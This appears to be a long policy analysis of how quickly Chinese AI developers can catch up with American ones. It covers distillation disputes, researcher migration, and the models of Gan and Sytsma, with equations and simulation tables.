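The Korea Times reported that Beijing rejected the charges as "unfounded accusations", accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", and said many AI companies distil models. Chinese officials had taken a similar position at talks in Chengdu in July. According to NDTV, they said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

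An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in promoting its own account.

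Measurements of the lag give the official's claim only limited support. The lag fell from its 14-month peak in May 2024, before the earliest date the agencies give, although they say the activity may have started sooner. Distillation may, however, help explain how Chinese developers have since kept pace with faster American progress.

The volume of copied text suggests that distillation matters most in post-training. The six companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of that. Post-training uses far less text. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned R1 on about 805,000 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. A few billion tokens from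 a stronger model could therefore supply an entire fine-tuning set, but could not replace pretraining.

Whether R1 depended on distillation is still disputed. The agencies list it among the models that DeepSeek trained with American outputs. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, couldn't rule out copying but thought that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 had shown that copying was unnecessary.

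The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. CyberScoop's list of skills from the advisory includes answering questions, writing and agentic work, while R1 became famous for mathematics. The list of source models also includes Grok 4, which came out about six months after R1, so part of that list must concern later versions or other models.

The dispute matters for policy because a leader can act against distillation within months, without building anything. American companies have already strengthened their defences. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up, their lag should grow noticeably during 2027. The loss of rented chips will make the result harder to interpret, since it affects the same developers at the same time. American companies also can't prevent distillation completely while they sell access to their models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea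 Times that Washington, after years of controlling chips, seems to be discovering that a model's outputs can also transfer technology.

### Researchers take years to train

A researcher typically needs four years for a first degree and five or six for a doctorate, so a country that expands its universities today will get most of the benefit in the late 2030s. Yang Zhilin finished his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 11 years after he finished his first degree.

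A growing number of Chinese researchers never study abroad. In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could follow, 145, or 53.5 percent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had spent time at an American institution, and most of them are now in China. Their 2025 edition, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

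Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, seem to find the opposite. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. The results differ mostly because the studies chose their samples differently. People who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, so a sample of DeepSeek's authors reveals little about how many Chinese researchers leave the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for measuring that, but everyone in it had arrived by 2019, so it can't show how many younger people now stay in China from the start.

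A growing share of AI researchers appears to work in China. Authors at Chinese institutions made up 11 percent of a sample from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 28 percent in 2022, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese students have faced visa delays and proposed bans since 2018.

Stanford's AI Index reports a more dramatic figure, an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. The underlying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the fall may come from more people leaving. The data also leave out talent in China, which makes them a poor guide to movement between the two countries. The change is small compared with the number of people already in the United States. Net arrivals fell from about 325 at the 2022 peak to 26 in 2025. These figures are probably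 monthly, which would make the drop about 3,600 people a year, or 1.6 percent of the 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors the index counts in the country.

Visa and education policy builds a research workforce slowly but can damage one quickly. Suppose a country admits 1,000 foreign doctoral students a year, each takes five years to graduate, and 900 then stay. If it closes admissions for two years, its laboratories see no change for five years, then get 1,800 fewer new researchers over the sixth and seventh. Reopening admissions can't replace those graduates on time. If the country instead withdraws work permits from 1,800 experienced researchers, it loses them within months, and training replacements takes at least five years.

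The follower can gain just as quickly by hiring the leader's researchers. Hiring someone who has spent ten years in the leader's laboratories takes a few months and brings skills that would take a decade to develop at home. Even a few people can matter. Of the ten researchers who left for China in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies and two took leading positions at large technology firms. But a follower can recruit only as many experienced people as the leader has trained and is willing to lose.

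### What a follower can't copy

Some knowledge moves only with people. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser from Canada. No laboratory succeeded with published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Scholars call this know-how tacit, because the people who have it can't fully write it down. In AI it includes judging whether a long training run is going wrong and which results from small experiments will hold at full scale. China now produces much of this know-how itself. Ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers have worked or studied only in China.

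The follower may also be unable to learn methods that a laboratory never publishes, at least until a product reveals that they exist. Distillation doesn't help much, since a model's answers don't contain the record of experiments that led to it. The follower also gets no help with problems the leader hasn't solved yet, so it has to run more failed experiments of its own as it catches up.

Computing power sets another limit. Guo and colleagues conclude that, to learn to reason, a good base model needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. Knowing the method doesn't provide these. R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning in that field. The problem is worse for experiments that work only at large scale. An experiment that takes a month on 16,000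 chips would take 16 months on 1,000 chips, which is more than twice China's current lag.

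## Calculating catch-up time, and what changing one factor does

A follower copies part of the leader's progress and has to discover the rest for itself. Gan gives each part its own term in an equation. With numbers filled in, the equation shows how long the follower would need to catch up and how much one policy could change that time.

### Two sources of progress

Call the capability gap G. Each month the follower advances by

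a + δG

points. Here a is the progress it makes through its own research, and δG is what it gains through diffusion. The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for a fixed share of the gap, so a follower with δ = 0.1 picks up a tenth of the remaining gap every month. A wide gap leaves a lot to copy, and a follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy.

Growth economists use the same rule for technology that spreads between countries. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country that imports its AI and closes a share of its distance to the world frontier each period. The share depends on how open the economy is and how well its firms and workers absorb new technology. Because the country does no research of its own, it gets ever closer to a fixed frontier without reaching it. In Gan's model, the follower closes the remaining gap with its own research.

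In the earlier example, the two programmes are 12 points apart and the leader advances 2 points a month, so the lag is six months. The follower keeps pace, so a + 12δ = 2. Many combinations of a and δ satisfy this equation, from a follower that does everything itself to one that copies nearly everything. Gan chooses among them using the AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year catch-up time.

### Why six months behind can mean twelve months to catch up

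When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ.

This reaches zero when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ.

The lag is easier to find. A follower that has been keeping pace moves at a + δG₀, and so did the leader, which therefore crossed the gap in G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

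T* / lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises without limit as copying becomes more important. It equals 2 when u is about 3.92. A follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up must therefore get 80 percent of its points from diffusion (3.92 of every 4.92). In the example, a is 0.41 points a month and δ is 0.133.

| Months since the halt | Gap (points) | Gain from diffusion (points a month) | Follower's total speed (points a month) |
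|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.94 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest, by which time it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

The follower would reach the leader's present position sooner if the leader kept advancing than if it stopped. A leader that stays 12 points ahead keeps producing new work to copy, so the follower maintains its speed of 2 points a month and reaches that position in six months, though the leader will be 12 points past it by then.

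scaling01's 11-month forecast for reaching Mythos Preview is close to Gan's 12 months but doesn't confirm it, because the forecast relies on a trend from a period when Chinese developers were learning from a leader that was still advancing. The forecast is longer than the lag mostly because Mythos Preview was far above the American trend.

The closest thing to a real halt was the year after GPT-4's release, when American progress nearly stopped and the lag grew to twice its usual length. This fits Gan's equation, but it is weak evidence because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023 and doesn't show how far behind Chinese developers were when GPT-4 came out.

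### When the leader keeps moving

If the leader advances at v points a month, the gap changes by v − a − δG. It stops changing when the follower's total speed equals the leader's, which happens at

G* = (v − a) / δ.

The gap moves towards this level from any starting point. The remaining distance halves every ln(2)/δ months, which is 5.2 months in the example.

Under the formula, the follower reaches parity only if its own research, without any copying, is faster than the leader's progress. If the leader is faster, G* is above zero and the follower never draws level. If the two speeds are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the example, the follower's own research would have to become more than 4.9 times as fast, rising from 0.41 to over 2 points a month. A fivefold increase would bring parity after about 30 months, and a sixfold increase after about 12.

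A slower leader is also hard to overtake in Gan's model, because the follower slows down as it gets closer. If a power shortage halved the leader's speed, the gap would settle at 4.5 points. The follower would reach parity in a year only if it kept moving at 2 points a month. Even if the leader slowed to 0.41 points a month, a fifth of its present speed, the follower would never pass it.

This bears on a dispute about slowing AI development. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, raises the possibility that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing work on those models might slow everyone, even without a treaty. In Gan's equation, slowing the leader does slow the follower, as mtslive suggests, and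 the follower eventually matches the leader's speed as long as that speed is at least a. But the gap also shrinks, and once it is down to 4.5 points, the follower could catch a halted leader in 6.8 months instead of 12.

### One policy at a time

A policy that acts on one input changes either a or δ. The figures below come from putting a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time into the formulas above, which assume constant speeds. These figures are not in Gan's paper.

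| Change | Catch-up time if the leader halts | Where the gap settles if the leader keeps its pace | Lag at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 12 points | 6.0 months |
| Follower has twice the chips for research | 10.0 months | 10.7 points | 5.4 months |
| Own research doubles | 8.2 months | 8.9 points | 4.5 months |
| Diffusion doubles | 8.2 months | 6.0 points | 3.0 months |
| Both double | 6.0 months | 4.5 points | 2.2 months |
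| Own research halves | 16.4 months | 13.5 points | 6.8 months |
| Diffusion halves | 16.3 months | 24 points | 12.0 months |
| Diffusion stops | 29.5 months | grows by 1.6 points a month | no limit |

If the leader halts, the follower catches up in almost the same time whether it doubles its own research or its diffusion. Diffusion contributes most at the start and the follower's own research contributes most at the end, and with these numbers the two effects balance. If the leader keeps moving, doubling the follower's own research reduces the gap by about a quarter, while doubling diffusion halves it. The follower always stays far enough behind to have more to copy, so faster diffusion keeps helping.

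Faster copying can't close the gap, however large δ becomes, as long as the leader outpaces the follower's own research. A follower that only wants to sell cheap models a few months behind the frontier might reasonably focus on copying, but it has to build up its own research if it wants to match the leader.

The row for chips depends on another of Gan's assumptions, that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Doubling the chips then makes research 41 percent faster, while doubling research speed takes four times as many chips. On this assumption, a follower that doubled its research chips and changed nothing else would cut a six-month lag by less than three weeks. It would need more than 24 times as many chips to reach parity through chips alone.

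The table may understate the effect of a single measure, because a and δ are probably linked. A developer needs chips to train a student model on a teacher's answers, and engineers who do their own research also understand other people's results better. More chips could therefore raise both terms. But even if both doubled, a gap of 4.5 points would remain.

Stealing a model changes neither term. Suppose spies copy the leader's best model and the gap falls to zero overnight. The AI Futures Project thinks this could happen, because American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. If the follower's research and diffusion then continued as before, half of the old gap would reopen within 5.2 months and 80 percent within a year. The follower would gain lasting parity only if the stolen model made its research much faster.

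*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress analysis, which found that America's compute advantage would imply a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. In Gan's model, the lag doubles when δ halves, so the institute's estimate would fit the model if distillation accounted for about half of all diffusion, and papers, open-weight models and people accounted for the rest.

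If that is right and distillation stopped completely tomorrow, a six-month lag would grow slowly. After about ten months, the lag would pass nine months, the figure in Tom's Hardware's projection, and then slowly approach 12 months. A government that expected quick results might abandon the measure before most of its effect had appeared.

### When computing power keeps growing

Assuming constant speeds keeps the algebra simple, but developers keep adding chips. In Gan's full model, the leader's and follower's compute each doubles every six months, so by the square-root rule their research capacity doubles every year. Better AI also speeds up research, which becomes ten times as fast over the period the model covers.

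That period has not started yet. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for a similar starting point, full automation of software engineering. Gan's results with growing compute therefore describe a faster race than today's.

Gan fits this version to the same lag and catch-up time, and the follower now closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Obstacles delay the follower a little less than under the simple formulas. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, compared with 16.3 under the simple formulas, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, compared with 13.8. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity has a similar effect, raising the catch-up time to 13.3 months.

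Growing compute matters more during an agreed pause, because the longer the pause lasts, the more chips a follower has if it secretly restarts. Officials who watched only the gap between the two countries' models would miss this, because that gap would stay the same.

As a follower gains chips, its catch-up time falls faster if it copies less, because its own research grows with its chips and diffusion doesn't. The table starts with Gan's baseline and adds four cases with the same six-month lag.

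| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
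| 0% | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in less time than its lag. The leader took six months to make the same progress, but it had fewer chips then than either country has now. The leader therefore has little time to react, despite its six-month lead.

Gan also uses these times in a game in which two governments decide whether to join a monitored pause and whether to cheat. With illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, the governments can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months.

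### How well the inputs hold up

The 12-month figure central to these calculations began as a judgment in a blog post by the AI Futures Project, which wrote its proposals in "the better part of a week" and called them tentative. The post showed no calculation for that figure or for its estimate of a four-to-eight-month American lead. Keeping the 12 months fixed and varying the lead within that range changes the results a good deal.

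| Lag | Diffusion's share of progress | Rise in own research needed for parity | Delay from a 10% cut in own research | Delay from a 10% cut in diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | more than 16.8 times | 0.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 6 months | 80% | more than 4.9 times | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 8 months | 58% | more than 2.4 times | 0.9 months | 0.4 months |

The delays in the last two columns assume that the leader has halted and the follower is still catching up. An American government that wanted time for a pause would gain more by stopping distillation than by slowing China's own research with chip controls if the lag is four months, but less if it is eight. The inputs are still too uncertain for the model to be used to choose between these two policies for that purpose.

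The comparison is more reliable when the leader keeps advancing. Halving diffusion then doubles the lag in all three cases, while halving own research adds only 3, 13 or 36 percent. The condition for parity is even more reliable, because it holds for any values of a and δ and for any kind of diffusion that stops when the gap closes.

80,000 Hours, Epoch AI and CAISI report lags of six and a half to eight months, which fall in the upper half of the project's range. If diffusion still supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress, the catch-up time is twice the lag, or 13 to 16 months. If the catch-up time is instead a year, Chinese developers must be producing more of their progress themselves than Gan's baseline implies.

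No one has measured diffusion's share directly. Gan infers it from the lag and the catch-up time, so an error in either affects the estimate. mtslive looked for evidence of how much Chinese progress derives from American models, found mostly social media posts, and listed the share among the AI statistics it would be good to have. scaling01 concludes that distillation contributes something, but that how much is unknown. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Neaher was playing down distillation, which is only one channel of diffusion, so all the channels together could still account for a high share.

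Compute gives a rough check that doesn't use the AI Futures Project's year. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times China's computing power. By the square-root rule, China's own research should run at a quarter of the American pace. Since China has been roughly keeping up, diffusion must supply the other three quarters, so u is 3. With a lag of six and a half months, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months. In Gan's version with growing compute, the closest case is a follower with 27 percent of the leader's research speed, which needs 9.1 months to catch up.

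This check relies on the square-root rule, which Gan assumed rather than estimated. It also assumes that the two countries use their chips equally well and are equally willing to devote them to research. Still, it makes a catch-up time of nine to 12 months more plausible than the six months that the lag alone would suggest.

The American frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models, so constant speed describes the recent past fairly well. The simple formulas therefore suit the next year or so better than the version with growing compute, unless AI starts to speed up its own development sooner than the AI Futures Project expects.

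Treating capability as a single number also hides differences between fields. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was level with Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, as scaling01 notes. That month UK AISI and CAISI gave models ten attempts each at their simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, and the two best American models completed it six and seven times. One pair of values for a and δ can't describe both fields. Diffusion is probably faster for skills that any customer can observe and copy, such as ordinary programming, than for hacking, where American companies restrict what their public models will do. China could therefore reach parity in some fields before the average gap closes, and remain well behind in hacking after it has closed.

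## When a lead grows by itself and how late a follower can respond

In Gan's model, if the leader keeps its pace, the gap settles at a fixed size and delaying a policy only postpones its result. A policy that would halve the gap this year would still halve it five years from now. The follower faces a deadline only if the lead grows by itself, because the same policy then achieves less the longer the follower waits.

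Sytsma, whose RAND report gave the construction times for factories and data centres, describes three ways a lead in AI could grow by itself. Better models could do part of the research that produces the next ones. Wide use could generate data and experience that improve the models, which then attract more use. And income from AI could pay for chips and data centres that a poorer follower can't afford.

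Most technological leads have not lasted. In a summary of the report, Sytsma notes that other countries caught up with Britain in machinery, despite Britain's efforts to stop them, and later with the United States in semiconductors. DeepSeek's R1 narrowed a gap between models in January 2025, which seemed to repeat the pattern, but a country can close that gap while staying far behind in the use of AI and in the hardware to run it.

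### How long a lead would have to be

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an actor's technology and other strengths would be enough for "complete world domination". In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that such an advantage could arise even if AI progress is gradual. He reasoned that in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them, so if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company can keep its secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy can for decades.

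Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had wrongly assumed that a three-year lead stays a three-year lead while progress speeds up. Suppose each project finds 30 ideas a year and the leader has 90 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, a rival needs less than four months to find 90 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

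Whether the leader can build up such a stock depends on how much of its progress comes from ideas that aren't public. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

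One reader asked whether world domination would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in years, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". The distinction matters for any deadline based on months, because a constant six-month lag represents a larger gap in ideas as progress accelerates.

### Three linked gaps

Sytsma's model follows a leader and a follower over 20 years. It has a technology gap T (how good their AI is), a deployment gap D (how much work they have it do) and a hardware gap H (how much AI they can run). These produce an income gap Y. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, 1.61 five times and 4.61 a hundred times. With the symbols slightly simplified, the gaps change each year by

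dT/dt = φ₁ + λ₁T + β · min(D, H)

dD/dt = φ₂ + ρT + λ₂D − τ · max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = φ₃ + μY + λ₃H.

The three φ terms represent the head start, which fades after a set time. The λ terms are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ₁ means imitation closes the technology gap, and at −0.14 the gap halves in five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI widens the gap faster than imitation closes it, which could happen if AI improves itself.

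The other terms link the gaps. Deployment improves technology through learning (β), better technology encourages deployment (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ). The leader can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run, so only the smaller of D and H contributes to learning. When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the τ term reduces it. If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap is T + D, or T + H when hardware is the limit. Slower investment delays the income gap but doesn't by itself change whether a lead grows.

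With plenty of hardware, the gaps shrink to zero after the head start if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

The first condition requires that the gaps tend to close on average. The second requires that this tendency outweigh the feedback loop between learning and deployment. If either condition fails, even a small lead grows. When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead, and the second condition becomes λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

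In one of Sytsma's examples, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.0225, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.010, so the lead shrinks, though it would take about 30 years to halve. A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower by stopping the leader from using its better models everywhere. But if the leader puts enough of its income into hardware, only the leader can afford to overcome the shortage.

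### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for fast investment and the second for slow investment.

| Head start | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but income gap stays below hundredfold | Income gap reaches hundredfold within 20 years |
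|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 33.8% / 37.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 27.0% / 33.0% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 22.8% / 34.4% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 16.4% / 21.4% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start made the gaps larger but did not make growing leads more common. This follows from the equations, whose stability conditions do not depend on the head start. A follower that shortens the leader's head start by a few months gains time but doesn't change whether the lead grows.

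The lead can also grow very slowly. In the runs where it grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years. To reach a hundredfold gap in that time, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 did so through self-improving AI. These took about ten years on average, and some took only three. Another 80 runs reached the gap mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the loop between learning and deployment. Without self-improving AI, the median time to reach it was about 14.5 years.

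These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of runs had self-improving AI by assumption. Given the other ranges, a positive λ₁ always makes the lead grow, so these choices determined most of the divergence. The lead shrank in more than half of the roughly 1,500 remaining runs, and only about one in 18 of them reached a hundredfold gap. In this model, reinvestment can make a lead permanent, but it rarely produces an extreme one within 20 years.

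The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for AI quality, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Multiplying these numbers by today's rate of software progress gives about 0.5 a year. But this calculation gives the leader a constant speed advantage, while λ₁ makes the advantage grow with the gap. With a constant advantage, imitation could eventually hold the gap at a fixed size, as in Gan's model.

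### Acting when the leader is five times as rich

Sytsma then tested whether either of two policy packages could still prevent a hundredfold gap if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own. The broader package, full-stack denial, limits the leader's access to advanced computing, supply chains and new infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts both learning from deployment and reinvestment in hardware by a fifth, tightens the hardware bottleneck by 40 percent, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. The narrower package, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, procurement bans and rules on trusted suppliers to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. At medium strength, it lowers learning by a tenth, ρ by a fifth and λ₂ by 0.02. For both packages, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

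| Package | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided with self-improving AI | Average delay if not avoided | Hundredfold gap avoided without it | Average delay if not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| | medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| | strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment | weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
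| | medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| | strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

The results without self-improving AI come from only about 80 runs. Some of the successes may be runs in which the gap would have reached hundredfold after the 20-year limit. But under medium denial, 60.2 percent of these runs ended with a gap below fiftyfold, so most of them were not close to hundredfold.

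Both packages combine several measures, so the test doesn't show what a single policy would do, but Sytsma's equations can give a rough answer. The table below uses values from a RAND report example with strong learning from deployment, scarce hardware and no self-improving AI. It shows how long the logarithmic gap takes to double once the head start is over. A doubling turns a twofold income gap into a fourfold one, and the next turns that into a sixteenfold one. The resulting doubling times are not in the report.

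| Change | Time for the gap to double |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 years |
| λ₃ lower by 0.02 | 4.9 years |
| λ₁ lower by 0.04 | 5.0 years |
| Learning from deployment cut by a fifth | 5.6 years |
| Reinvestment in hardware cut by a fifth | 6.2 years |
| All four together | 12.6 years |
| Ecosystem containment | 5.0 years |

The best single measure adds 1.7 years. All four together add eight years, compared with about 3.7 if their effects simply added up. Each measure weakens a different link in the same loop, which leaves less growth for the others to restrain. Containment does poorly because two of its three changes affect only the leader's wish to deploy more AI, which the leader can't act on anyway when hardware is the limit.

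Denial fails against self-improving AI in the simulations largely because Sytsma assumed it would barely slow the self-improvement. The average positive λ₁ was about 0.25. Lowering it to 0.21 lengthens the gap's doubling time from 2.8 years to 3.3 if nothing else drives the gap. A policy with a larger effect on AI research would work better, but nobody has measured how much chip controls or limits on distillation would change λ₁.

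Acting early helps most when AI improves itself. In that case, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if it began early, but in only 11.5 percent if it began when the gap was already fivefold. Sytsma concludes more generally that a weak early response beats a strong late one. Without self-improving AI, however, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. A follower in that situation could reasonably take some time to prepare a stronger response.

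If AI improves itself, a follower facing a fivefold gap has little time to build. The gap grows to hundredfold in about four years if λ₁ is 0.25, and in about two if λ₁ is 0.5. The follower could build data centres in that time, and perhaps a chip factory if it already had the machines, but it could not develop EUV lithography.

Real governments would also struggle to use the trigger. The model starts with equal incomes, but American income per person is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Denial is also a poor fit for China because the United States and its allies control most of the advanced chips and machines that the package would restrict. A follower might have to speed up its own progress instead.

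### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can do everything a human worker can and so replace labour completely. In one of the report's appendices, which relaxes this assumption, a lead can still grow by itself, though perhaps at a different speed. Suppose AI does a tenth as much work as people. Ten percent more AI then adds about 0.9 percent to a country's effective labour if AI and people are interchangeable, and 2.4 percent if they are only partial substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2). Once AI does 16 times as much work as people, the same increase adds 9.4 and 8 percent respectively. Partial substitution can therefore strengthen an early lead in deployment and weaken a later one.

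The model also leaves out alliances, politics, third countries, and trade in goods and services, and it assumes that AI systems stay under human control. In another appendix, Sytsma acknowledges most of these gaps but replies that the model is meant to identify conditions under which leads grow, and that these conditions don't depend on any single assumption. That argument supports the claim that such conditions could exist, but it doesn't make the percentages more reliable. Sytsma also tried other values for capital's share of income and for depreciation, which hardly changed the results, but λ₁ affects them much more than either.

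If the follower in the model copied a growing share of the gap as it fell further behind, Sytsma expects that fewer leads would grow and that those that did would stop at a very large but finite size. The follower could still end up a hundred times poorer than the leader.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether a follower faces a deadline depends mainly on whether λ₁ is positive, which the simulations can't determine. Evidence from inside AI companies shows large gains in parts of the work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as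 productive, which the company thought was somewhat too high.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated how much eight times the code speeds up research. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa settled on about 2.5 because AI speeds up unimportant code the most. Progress also depends on computing power. By one estimate that Kwa cites, the rate of progress rises with researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and making them 2.5 times as productive makes it 1.7 times as fast. If AI code is much longer than human code for the same purpose, the true gain is smaller.

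For a follower, the difference between the two countries' tools matters more than the leader's total gain. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's staff were producing 2.5 times as much code as before AI. By Kwa's formulas, tools of that quality make progress 1.3 times as fast. All else being equal, a laboratory with the mid-2026 tools would progress about 38 percent faster than one with tools two quarters older. That advantage is considerable, but it reinforces itself only if the gap between the laboratories' tools keeps widening.

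OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work and running a record number of experiments per researcher. OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck and experiments need computing power.

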